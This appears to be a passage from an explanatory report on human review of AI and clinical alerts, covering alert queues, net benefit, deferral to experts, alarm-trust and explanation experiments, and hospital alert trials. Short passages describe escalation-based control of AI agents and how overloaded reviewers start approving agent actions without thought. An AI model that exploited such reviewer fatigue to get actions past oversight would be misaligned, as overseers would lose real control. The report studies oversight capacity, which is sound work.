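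If one reviewer were always on duty and the 114 alerts in the hospital example came at a steady average rate over 24 hours, the mean wait for review would be 38 minutes. Raising specificity to 95% would cut the wait to about 8 minutes. Fewer false alarms can therefore help sick patients by shortening the wait, even where staff eventually investigate every alert.

A second reviewer helps even more. With 5 alerts an hour and two people sharing the queue, the mean wait falls from 50 minutes to about 2. Sharing also helps when the workload per person stays the same. If two reviewers each handle a separate queue of 5 alerts an hour, the mean wait is 50 minutes, but it falls to about 23 if they share one queue of 10 an hour.

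*SARC* (2026), a proposed design for controlling AI agents (software that carries out tasks by itself), treats escalations as this kind of queue. It compares the expected wait for a human operator with how long the agent's action can still be reversed. If the wait is longer, the organization has to add operators, escalate fewer actions, or block that type of action.

Some escalations can wait too long even when the average wait is acceptable. Suppose a bank can recall an agent's payments for up to 30 minutes, and one operator receives 4 escalations an hour. The mean wait is 20 minutes, but about a quarter of the escalations wait more than 30. *SARC* denies the action whenever no operator can get to it in time. That prevents irreversible mistakes, but an understaffed company would also block a lot of legitimate payments.

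AI assistance can make queues longer even when it saves work. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a team in which AI drafts answers and a person checks them. Most checks are quick, but some errors come back later and take a long time to correct. Suppose that 19 in 20 tasks take five minutes and the twentieth takes an hour and a half. The average time per task falls from 10 minutes to 9.25, but at 5 tasks an hour the mean wait rises from 50 minutes to 78, because each long task delays everything behind it. A manager who tracked only the average time per task would see an improvement and miss the longer wait.

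According to the same paper, AI can rescue an overloaded team only if it reduces the total human time the work needs, including corrections, and if enough of the tasks go through it. More careful checking isn't always the right response to a shortage of reviewers, because it may prevent some corrections but also makes everyone else wait.

### Counting staff limits when judging a model

Net benefit is a standard way to judge whether a medical prediction model is worth using. It weighs true positives against false positives, with a weight that comes from a threshold probability, p. This is the risk at which a doctor would be equally willing to act or not. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains how p sets the weight. A doctor with a threshold of 10% treats the harm of a false positive as one ninth of the benefit of a true positive. For N patients, the formula is:

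Net benefit = true positives/N − (false positives/N) × p/(1 − p)

With a threshold of 5% in the hospital example, finding one case is worth 19 unnecessary investigations. The tool's net benefit is 16 − 98/19, or 10.8 per 1,000 patients, which is as good as finding 10.8 cases with no false alarms. Investigating everyone would have a net benefit of −31.6, so the tool looks well worth having.

The choice of threshold can affect whether using a model is better than treating every patient. *Robust and Explainable Bicuspid Aortic Valve Diagnosis Using Stacked Ensembles on Echocardiography* (2026) tested a model that looks for a malformed heart valve on ultrasound scans. The model did better at thresholds above about 23%, but treating everyone was slightly better at lower ones.

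The ordinary calculation also includes the benefit of acting on every alert. Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, proposed calculating "realized net benefit", which is what a hospital can achieve with its existing resources. In the example, a nurse who investigates 40 alerts at random achieves only 3.8 of the 10.8. If she investigates the highest-risk alerts first, she achieves about 10.3. Almost all of the loss therefore comes from investigating alerts in random order, and a hospital could discover this before the tool goes live.

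Singh and colleagues used a hypothetical model for admitting patients to intensive care. An absolute limit, such as three free beds, reduced the realized net benefit. A relative limit let the hospital convert surgical beds for patients at very high risk, which recovered some of the benefit but increased the penalty for false positives. Accounting for the limits also changed which patients should get the beds, so a hospital can't simply choose a threshold first and work out staffing later.

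Jung, Kashyap and colleagues (2020), in *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice*, studied a case where staff need days to respond. Their model predicted which patients at Stanford Hospital would die within twelve months, so that doctors could offer them advance care planning, a conversation about the care they would want if they became too ill to say. The researchers simulated 5,000 days of admissions, using records of 178 patients whom a palliative care nurse had assessed. Doctors could hold one to five of these conversations a day, and some patients went home before theirs was finished.

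Both the daily limit and early discharge could reduce the benefit significantly. Following up missed patients after discharge recovered part of the lost benefit. It was likely to do more good than adding capacity inside the hospital, because extra ward staff can't help patients who have already left.

The simulation may still have overestimated capacity. Jung and colleagues limited how many correctly flagged patients doctors could help each day, so false alarms apparently didn't count toward the limit. They also relied on one nurse's judgment of who was suitable, and on cost figures from a trial that collected its data in 2002 and 2003.

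*APLUS* (Wornow, Gyang Ross and colleagues, 2023) presents software that simulates every step between a prediction and a treatment. The paper applies it to peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries in the limbs that doctors often miss because about half of patients have no symptoms. Its *Tutorial (PAD)* describes two ways of using a model's predictions. In one, a team of nurses reviews each day's predictions together, so they can compare patients and follow up with those at highest risk first. In the other, each doctor gets an alert during a patient's visit and decides alone, without being able to compare that patient with the others.

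In the tutorial, about 35 patients visit each day and a specialist can see two. The doctors' version assumes an 80% chance that the doctor reads the alert, a 95% chance that she then orders a test, and an 80% chance that the patient completes the arrangements for seeing the specialist. At these rates, about 61% of the flagged patients who need a specialist would complete all three steps, and the specialist might still have no free appointment. The 80% reading rate may be too high, since the tutorial cites studies in which doctors overrode up to 96% of alerts. The software can rerun the simulation with lower rates to show whether a hospital would gain more from a better model or from another specialist.

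Such simulations are still fairly rare. *In Silico Evaluation of Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a review of research that simulates care with decision support, found that only six of the studies (29%) used this event-by-event method. It also noted that the APLUS paper presented a general framework but discussed only the artery disease case. *Computable Phenotype for Identifying Undiagnosed Hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos Syndrome*, a study plan for a connective tissue disorder, would add another. Stanford Medicine's *Stanford develops AI tool to identify peripheral artery disease* reports that a model for artery disease is now running on Stanford's patients. Comparing the simulation's forecasts with those patients' outcomes would be a more demanding test than another simulation.

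### Deciding who gets which case

Reviewers differ in what they are good at, so an organization can also gain by choosing who handles each alert. In an approach called "learning to defer," a system learns when to decide a case itself and when to pass it to a person. Many early methods chose whoever was most likely to be right, so they would send every case to an analyst who was better than everyone else at everything.

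Sending the best analyst as many alerts as she can take, and the rest to her colleagues, isn't ideal. Suppose Ana would judge a simple alert correctly 95% of the time and a difficult one 90% of the time, and Ben would judge them correctly 90% and 60% of the time. Each has time for one alert. If the simple alert arrives first and goes to Ana, Ben gets the difficult one, and together they make an average of 1.55 correct decisions. Swapping the alerts raises the average to 1.8.

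*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for dividing fraud alerts among human analysts and an automatic classifier. Most of the researchers worked at Feedzai, which makes fraud detection software. The method estimates how likely each analyst and the classifier are to be right about each alert, then assigns a whole batch at once, within a limit on each person's workload. To learn what the analysts are good at, it needs only one person's past decision on each case, which is what most companies have.

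In tests on artificial bank account applications with nine simulated analysts, the method reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. In one scenario, the cost per 100 alerts was 4.0 with random assignment and 3.4 with the new method. The method did better than the alternatives in five of six scenarios. In the sixth, where wrongly rejecting an honest customer cost very little, it was no better than random assignment.

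Unlike real analysts, simulated ones don't get bored, argue with the system or change how they work when it starts sending them different cases. Alves and colleagues recognized that, with real staff, the best analyst's error rate may rise if she gets the hardest cases, and a manager who judges staff by error rates would then penalize her for her skill. They suggested occasionally giving everyone some random cases so that managers could compare analysts fairly.

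More recent methods learn while running. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) learns which person or model suits which task while keeping each within a long-run limit. But a system can meet a long-run limit and still overload staff on a Monday if the rest of the week is quiet, which is why Alves and colleagues set limits for each batch. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) makes the penalty for passing a case to an expert depend on how busy the experts are at the time. A system could then escalate a doubtful case on a quiet afternoon and handle a similar one itself when the queue is long. This is sensible for minor cases, but a customer with a serious complaint may object if the length of the queue decides whether a person reads it.

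### What the models leave out

Most of these calculations assume that people work equally well regardless of workload. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), a model of escalation and congestion, explicitly treats human decisions as perfect and constant, and leaves fatigue to future research. Workload can also change how long a task takes. *Routing and staffing in emergency departments* (2022) draws on evidence that a patient's time on a ward depends on the number of patients per nurse, so its queueing model allows for this. If nurses work more slowly when overloaded, a backlog makes itself worse.

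*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers who tire as an AI agent escalates more of its actions to them. Safety in the model is highest when the agent escalates only some of its actions, because a reviewer who gets hundreds a day starts approving them without much thought. The result comes from applying the model to scored data, with no human reviewers.

In the hospital example, investigating more alerts could mean finding fewer true cases. Suppose a nurse investigates 40 alerts a day and recognizes 90% of the true cases among them, finding about 5.1. If her manager tells her to get through 80, and haste cuts her recognition rate to 40%, she finds about 4.5. The percentages are invented, but laboratory experiments have measured how false alarms change people's responses, and a hospital could measure how its own staff respond.

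The simple versions also treat all cases as equally serious. A patient with a 10% chance of a fatal bleed probably needs attention before one with a 60% chance of a mild infection, but a ranking by probability alone would put the infection first. Ranking patients by how much they would benefit from a prompt response would be better, because it accounts for both the danger and whether treatment can help. Hospitals often know much less about this benefit than about the probability. Severity can also change while patients wait, so a ranking made at eight in the morning may be wrong by noon.

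Finally, investigating alerts takes staff away from other patients. Of the nurse's 40 random alerts, about 34 are false, and they take up nearly six hours of her shift. *Estimating the opportunity costs of bed‐days* proposes valuing a hospital bed partly by the health the next patient in line loses by not getting it. The loss from false alerts likewise depends on what the nurse would otherwise have done with those six hours. If she would have done paperwork, the loss may be small, but if she would have checked on patients after surgery, the alerts could do more harm than good. Net benefit usually gives every false alarm the same weight, even though ten minutes of a nurse's time matters much more on a night when two of her colleagues are off sick.

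## Laboratory experiments on how people respond to warnings and explanations

In laboratory experiments, people's responses to alarms depend on how often they expect the alarms to be true, whereas the calculations in the previous section mostly treat a nurse's response to an alert as fixed. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90% of people responded to alarms at about the rate they expected them to be true. If they expected three alarms in four to be true, they responded to about three in four. The other 10% responded to either all alarms or none.

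Matching works badly for anyone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. When 75% of alarms are true, a person who responds to a random 75% of them makes the right choice 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), compared with 75% for someone who responds to every alarm. When few alarms are true, matching leaves most real cases unanswered. In the first hospital example, 18 of 116 alerts were true. A nurse who matched that rate by picking alerts at random would respond to about 18 of them and reach about 3 of the 18 sick patients.

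Real nurses can look at the patient or the chart, so they don't pick at random. But checking takes time, and false alarms also affect how people behave when no alarm is sounding.

### Acting on an alarm and trusting its silence

Joachim Meyer proposed in 2004 that trust in an alarm has two parts, compliance (acting when the alarm sounds) and reliance (getting on with other work while it is silent). Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, explain that a rational person would base compliance on the alarm's positive predictive value, the share of alarms in which something is wrong, and reliance on its negative predictive value, the share of silences in which nothing is wrong. False alarms reduce the positive predictive value, and misses reduce the negative predictive value.

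*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested how 32 students responded to alarm errors. Each student tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key if it left its safe range. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The third group's alarm caught all 40 failures in 80 trials but also sounded on 32 of the 40 normal trials. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew beforehand which kind of error to expect.

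False alarms hurt performance more than misses did. Students whose alarm often sounded falsely took an average of 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for students with a perfect alarm. Students with no alarm noticed the same failures in 0.91 seconds. The students who had frequent false alarms still agreed with 93% of the true ones, so they weren't ignoring them. Dixon and colleagues think they were slow because they double-checked the gauge first.

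These students also tracked the target worse before any alarm had sounded, even though their alarm never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm went off. Misses had a narrower effect, drawing students' attention away from the joystick without slowing their response to an alarm, which took 0.37 seconds.

One possible reason is that people notice false alarms more easily than misses. Wiczorek and colleagues tried to rule this out by having 60 students look for the digit 3 in blurred images, each following a red cue (threat) or a green one (no threat). Students learned after every image whether they had been right, so misses were as visible as false alarms. Making the green cue less reliable (75% correct instead of 95%) barely changed how students responded to red cues. But students whose red cue was only 75% correct ignored the green cue, even though it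 was right 90% of the time. The researchers suggest that people may fear causing a miss more than a false alarm, so any loss of trust makes them more watchful.

If nurses behave similarly, false alarms on a ward both slow their responses and lead them to take attention from other patients while the monitor is quiet. The size of the effect may differ, because half of the trials in both experiments contained a real problem, compared with 2% of patients in the hospital example. Dixon and colleagues also had only about eight students in each group.

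The students in the digit experiment gave the cues too little weight, which is the opposite of automation bias. They would have distinguished threats more accurately if they had followed the cues every time.

### Explanations and wrong advice

An explanation could help with both problems if it showed people which advice to believe. In many early studies, people who saw explanations made more accurate decisions. But the AI was usually much better at the task than the participants, so anything that made them follow its advice more often would have raised their scores. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

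Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. For *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), they recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer law school admission questions. Some worked alone. Others saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and some of them also saw an explanation, such as highlighted phrases from the review. On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw only the recommendation and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%.

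The average barely changed because two effects canceled out. On beer reviews and law school questions, explanations of the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on book reviews, the same kind of explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could already judge those reviews correctly by themselves, and Bansal and colleagues think participants may have learned to discount the AI after seeing its obvious mistakes.

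Training doesn't remove the problem. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to judge whether the patients in nine written cases of acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without.

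The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, reports that a standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 points with them. A systematically biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points. Adding explanations reduced that loss by 2.3 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

The biased model's explanations highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Following an AI that is usually right can be sensible, so the fall in accuracy doesn't prove that the clinicians were careless. But the explanations gave them a visible reason to doubt this model, and they mostly didn't benefit from it.

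*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons in which explanations also added little. Each surgeon read 25 brain scans first without AI, then with the AI's prediction, and then with an image showing which areas had influenced the prediction.

| Task | Alone | With AI advice | With advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
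| Beer reviews | 82% | 89% | 88% |
| Brain scans | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Respiratory failure, standard AI | 73% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Respiratory failure, biased AI | 73% | 61.7% | 64.0% |

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found the same pattern in an experiment on advice from AI that combines several kinds of data. Explanations improved participants' overall performance and raised their acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

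Explanations look more helpful in studies where all the AI's advice is correct. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but its participants saw only correct advice. A hospital could learn from this result that explanations can persuade clinicians, but not whether they help clinicians catch a faulty system.

### Whether people improve on the AI

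Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured effects with Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference.

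Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered far more. The combination outperformed both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues give two examples from the same research team, and the AI was 73% accurate in both. People classified birds with 81% accuracy on their own and 90% with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy on their own and 69% with the AI, which was still less accurate than the AI alone.

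Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, human review may become less useful as models improve, because more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews. A person may still be needed for legal or ethical reasons, which these experiments didn't cover.

Most of that evidence concerns older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyze experiments with generative AI, which produces text or images. By October 26, 2026, the agents had included 420 papers. The results were similar. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments. All the papers had been through peer review, which takes time, so many probably tested models that companies have since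 replaced.

This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues treat that result as exploratory, because they tested many such associations and experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways. Another reason for caution is that if an AI is better than its users, an explanation that merely makes them agree with the AI more often will also increase their gains.

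### When checking costs less than starting again

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh whether checking is worth the effort. Suppose a reviewer's AI is wrong one time in five, and each mistake she accepts takes up an hour of her time later. If she accepts everything, she loses 12 minutes per case on average. If doing the task herself takes 15 minutes and checking the explanation takes just as long, she may as well accept the advice. If a better explanation cuts the check to 5 minutes, checking every case and redoing the wrong ones takes 8 minutes on average, so checking becomes worthwhile.

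Five studies with 731 people tested this idea using mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. For some participants, it also highlighted a path to the exit it suggested, and when the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. Tracing the path is much easier than solving a large maze, but only slightly easier than solving a small one.

In the first study, highlighted paths reduced acceptance of wrong answers on the hardest mazes (50 by 50 squares). They made no notable difference on small or medium mazes, although Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected a benefit on medium ones too. In later studies, people accepted fewer wrong answers when explanations were easier to follow and when correct answers paid more. The effect of pay matters for organizations because a reviewer rewarded only for speed has less reason to check even a very clear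 explanation.

Fok and Weld (2023) make a similar argument in *In Search of Verifiability* and compare it with earlier research. They list 29 tests of explanations across different tasks and ask whether each explanation let people verify the answer. In all five tests where it did, people and AI together did better than either alone. The same happened in three of the other 24 tests, but in those three it also happened without explanations.

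The split is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, which makes a neat fit easier to find. Their examples still make the distinction clear. If an AI says Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trustworthy biography, a reader can check the answer in seconds. But if it calls a film review positive and highlights the praise, the reader still has to read the rest in case the reviewer changes their mind.

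Many warnings in real organizations are more like the film review. A list of factors behind a reoffending score may show how the model reached it, but nobody can verify today whether a person will commit a crime next year. Marking a suspected bleed on a head scan could help a radiologist confirm a true alert quickly. It would help less with a scan that the AI had called normal, because she would have to search the whole image for anything it had missed.

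The argument partly explains Jabbour and colleagues' results. An explanation that highlights bone density may show that the AI's reasoning is unsound, but it doesn't supply the right diagnosis, so the clinician still has to make one. Yet these clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI, and they could have returned to that level by ignoring the biased predictions. Some may not have recognized the highlighted area as a warning sign, in which case an easier check would not have been enough.

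Another approach is to explain the AI's uncertainty instead of its conclusion. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the evidence on ordinary explanations as conflicting, and cites studies in which information about uncertainty helped people recognize unreliable advice. This could help a busy reviewer choose which cases to check if the system is less confident when it is wrong, but it wouldn't help them catch mistakes the system makes with high confidence.

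### Making people think first

Designers can also make people form an opinion before they see the AI's advice, or make them wait for it. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing functions. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an experiment in which these measures led people to accept fewer of the AI's wrong predictions, but also fewer of its correct ones. Participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so an employer who chose a design based on staff preferences could easily pick the wrong one.

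In Bansal and colleagues' experiment with law school questions, the AI's advice appeared in a separate panel, which encouraged but did not require people to work out an answer before consulting it. Many said they used the AI to check their own work. Explanations still made people less accurate when the AI was wrong, perhaps because encouragement was too weak to stop them from looking at the panel first.

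Forcing people to think also makes each review longer. In the earlier queue with 5 alerts an hour, one extra minute per review would increase the mean wait from 50 minutes to about two hours. A hospital could limit the delay by requiring an independent opinion only for the most dangerous cases, or for a random sample.

### What a laboratory leaves out

Researchers in these experiments control what each person sees, and they know the right answer to every case, so they can measure how well people notice, understand and judge a signal. Most of the experiments leave out limits on staff time and the division of responsibility between coworkers, both of which Gaube and colleagues consider part of oversight.

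Competing duties matter, since Dixon and colleagues found that false alarms also hurt students' performance on their other task. Time pressure can also change how people work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as concentrating on borderline cases. The workshops were held to design interfaces, so they did not test which approach catches the most errors.

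The AI in laboratory experiments also makes mistakes often enough for people to learn from them. It was wrong on 16% of the beer and book reviews and 20% of the mazes. Bansal and colleagues' participants learned after every answer whether they were right. Someone who oversees a system that fails once in 500 cases may go weeks without seeing an error, and may never find out about the ones she accepted.

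Participants in these experiments also needed nobody's permission to act on their judgment. A clinician who diagnosed heart failure from a written case only had to record the answer. On a ward, a nurse who correctly believes an alert may still have to persuade a doctor who doesn't, while other patients wait.

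## Randomized trials of alerts in hospitals

In randomized trials on working wards, researchers choose at random which patients or wards get an alert. The groups should then be alike in other respects, so a large difference in deaths probably comes from the alert and what staff did about it.

Much research on hospital alerts does not examine their effects in use. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, covered 11 studies of systems that warn emergency departments about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Only three looked at what happened to patients or their care once a system was in use.

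### An accurate alert that didn't help

Acute kidney injury is a sudden fall in how well the kidneys filter the blood. It causes no symptoms, so doctors often miss it. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 15% of hospital patients develop it and that fewer than half of the cases appear in the patient's record. Many US health systems and Britain's National Health Service had already introduced alerts for it, with little evidence that they helped.

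Wilson and colleagues tested an alert at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island, four of them teaching hospitals. The alert used a fixed rule instead of AI. Patients met the rule if their creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, rose by 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours or to 1.5 times their lowest level in the past week. Between March 2018 and December 2019, the records software enrolled 6,030 adults who met the rule and randomly assigned each one to visible alerts or to silent ones, which it logged without showing to anyone.

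The alert popped up whenever someone authorized to order treatment opened the patient's chart. This included doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, but not ward nurses or pharmacists. The recipient could add the diagnosis to the record or follow a link to order blood tests, urine tests and kidney scans. Clicking to agree or disagree with the diagnosis silenced the alert for that person for 48 hours. Staff had attended training on how the alert worked, but the training didn't recommend any treatment.

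Nearly all the alerts were correct. Laboratory errors had wrongly identified only 11 of the 6,030 patients as having the condition. The alerts also slightly changed what doctors did.

| | Usual care | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| Intravenous drip ordered within 24 hours | 34.8% | 38.4% |
| Urine test within 24 hours | 14.9% | 17.0% |
| Kidney injury recorded by end of stay | 63.0% | 70.0% |
| Kidney specialist consulted within 14 days | 23.9% | 23.8% |
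| Worse kidney injury, dialysis or death within 14 days | 20.9% | 21.3% |
| Death within 14 days | 8.9% | 8.9% |

Patients did no better with alerts. The relative risk of worse kidney injury, dialysis or death was 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13), so alerts are unlikely to reduce this risk by more than about 7%.

The overall death rates hid a large difference between hospitals. At the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 of 379 patients with alerts died within 14 days (15.6%), compared with 33 of 386 without alerts (8.6%). At the four teaching hospitals, 7.9% died with alerts and 9.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Relative to the death rates without alerts, there were about 27 extra deaths at the non-teaching hospitals and about 27 fewer at the teaching hospitals.

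An outside safety board reviewed the trial four times while it was running, but its analyses combined all six hospitals. A hospital group that checks only its combined figures after introducing an alert could miss the same kind of problem.

### Why patients might have died

Chance is one possible explanation for the difference in deaths at the non-teaching hospitals. The p-value was 0.003, which suggests that chance alone would rarely produce such a difference, but Wilson and colleagues divided the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing that results varied. Six hospitals can be paired in 15 ways, so a striking result in one pair is less surprising than the p-value suggests. The planned test of whether the alert's effect varied among the six hospitals was borderline (p = 0.05).

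On the other hand, teaching status is an obvious way to divide hospitals, so treating it as one arbitrary pairing among 15 would be too strict. The death rate among patients without alerts wasn't unusually low either, since at 8.6% it matched the rate at the same two hospitals before the trial. Adjusting for how sick patients were at the start reduced the relative risk of death from 1.82 to 1.58, so differences in initial sickness explain only part of the gap.

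If the harm was real, nobody knows what caused it. The researchers suspected that extra intravenous fluid had overloaded some patients, but their analysis didn't support this. The type of clinician who received the alert didn't explain the deaths, and neither did the number of other alerts in the system. Three ideas remain:

- The alert may have distracted staff from more important care.
- Larger hospitals may have safeguards, for example against wrong drug doses, that smaller ones lack.
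- Doctors may have felt they had to do something, perhaps for fear of a lawsuit, even when a patient needed nothing.

The first two would be failures of capacity, but the trial has no direct evidence for either. Wilson and colleagues say it is premature to blame teaching status, since hospitals differ in many other ways. The result gives a small hospital good reason to watch its death rate closely after switching on an alert, but it comes from only two such hospitals, so it is weak evidence that small hospitals can't use alerts safely.

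### Giving doctors something specific to do

The lack of overall benefit is easier to explain. Acute kidney injury has many causes and no definitive treatment, so a doctor who learns that a patient has it may still not know what to do. The same team therefore ran another trial, with alerts for patients who were taking drugs that could make the injury worse. Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023) later published it in full as *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*. *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (Zoler) reports that the trial had more than 5,000 participants and that the alerts led doctors to stop significantly more of these drugs. Outcomes improved in one subgroup, but that result calls for the same caution as the deaths in the first trial.

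Clearer instructions don't guarantee a benefit. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested a kidney alert combined with a bundle of recommended care in a trial of 2,208 patients in China. Doctors diagnosed and treated more kidney injury, but patients' kidney outcomes were no better. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis of 13 studies, found no reduction in deaths, although patients whose doctors received alerts were less likely to get worse. In most of this research, staff responded to the warning, but their response had limited effect.

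### A warning built from nurses' records

A nurse who is worried about a patient tends to check on them more often and write more notes. She may have noticed that the patient is paler or slightly confused, hours before blood pressure or test results change much. Doctors don't easily see this pattern of extra checks and notes in the records. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of CONCERN, a system that uses machine learning to detect the pattern and estimate the risk that the patient will deteriorate within 24 hours.

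Every hour, the system updates a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list staff see when they log in. Staff don't have to click to dismiss it. Nurses, doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants all see the same icon, and they can open a page that shows the reasons for the score. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Rossetti describes the aim as "making nurses' expert instincts visible to the entire care team". A worried nurse can therefore point to the icon when she asks a doctor to come. The hospitals kept their existing rules for calling for help.

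The trial covered 74 units in two US health systems, each with an academic medical center and a community hospital. The researchers randomly assigned 37 units to CONCERN and 37 to usual care for a year. They analyzed 60,893 hospital stays, leaving out patients who were receiving palliative care or had asked not to be resuscitated.

Patients died in 181 of 33,024 hospital stays with CONCERN (0.55%), compared with 265 of 27,869 without it (0.95%). NEJM Journal Watch, which summarizes research for doctors, puts this at one death avoided for every 250 patients. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the hazard ratio was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.78), meaning that the risk of dying at any given moment was about 36% lower with CONCERN. Stays were also shorter, averaging 6.6 days instead of 7.2.

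Unplanned transfers to intensive care were 25% more likely with CONCERN. Rossetti and colleagues argue that early transfer gives staff a chance to prevent a crisis, so these extra transfers may be part of how the system saved lives. If so, a hospital whose intensive care beds are always full shouldn't expect the same benefit.

The trial's results warrant some caution. The usual-care group included 12 intensive care units and the CONCERN group only nine, so the raw death rates would differ even if the system did nothing. The adjusted figure accounts for this. Patients also moved between units with and without the system, so the researchers had to decide which unit to assign each death to.

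The analysis also counted a death only if it was the first serious event of the patient's stay, which excluded patients who died after an unplanned transfer to intensive care. More transfers could therefore make the death rate look lower. The adjusted results imply roughly 100 fewer deaths and 100 extra transfers. Nearly all of the extra transferred patients would have had to die for this rule alone to explain the drop in deaths.

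### Text messages about heart tracings

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, tested an AI that uses an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate a patient's risk of death. The trial involved 39 doctors and 15,965 patients in Taiwan. The AI flagged patients whose estimated risk was higher than that of 95% of the general population, about one in ten hospital patients.

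*Can EKGs read by AI save lives?* (Merschel, 2023) describes a trial in which an AI read patients' EKGs. When it flagged a patient as high-risk, the patient's doctor got a text message within minutes. Low-risk results went into the record without a message. The researchers didn't know what doctors should do after a warning, so they asked the doctors to take it seriously and choose the best care themselves. The doctors could order more tests, closer monitoring or intensive care.

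Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the other group (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). Most of the benefit was among high-risk patients, whose hazard ratio was 0.69, and they received more intensive care. Among them, 0.2% of the alert group died from heart problems, compared with 2.4% of the other group. The relative difference is large, but the number of deaths is small, roughly one or two instead of 19 if about a tenth of patients were high-risk. Thirteen of the researchers may profit if hospitals outside Taiwan's military system use the AI.

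Rohan Khera, a Yale cardiologist who wasn't involved, told Merschel that the benefit might come less from the AI's predictions than from the extra time and tests that flagged patients received. If the extra care is what helps, an alert is useful only where staff have time to provide it, and a cheaper way of choosing patients might work as well. Researchers could check this by giving the same extra care to patients chosen by a simple rule, such as one based on age and heart rate.

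Another problem is that each doctor could have patients in both groups, because the trial randomized individual patients, as Lin, Lin and Liu explain in *Applying an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiographic System for Reducing Mortality*. A doctor who spent an extra hour with a flagged patient may have had less time for an equally sick one in the comparison group. That would exaggerate the benefit of using the alert for everyone, since all the high-risk patients would then compete for the same hours and beds. The Hospitalist reports that another trial at a Taipei hospital, on heart attack alerts, randomized by date, so everyone who came on a given day received the same type of care.

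### Sepsis alerts and recent trials

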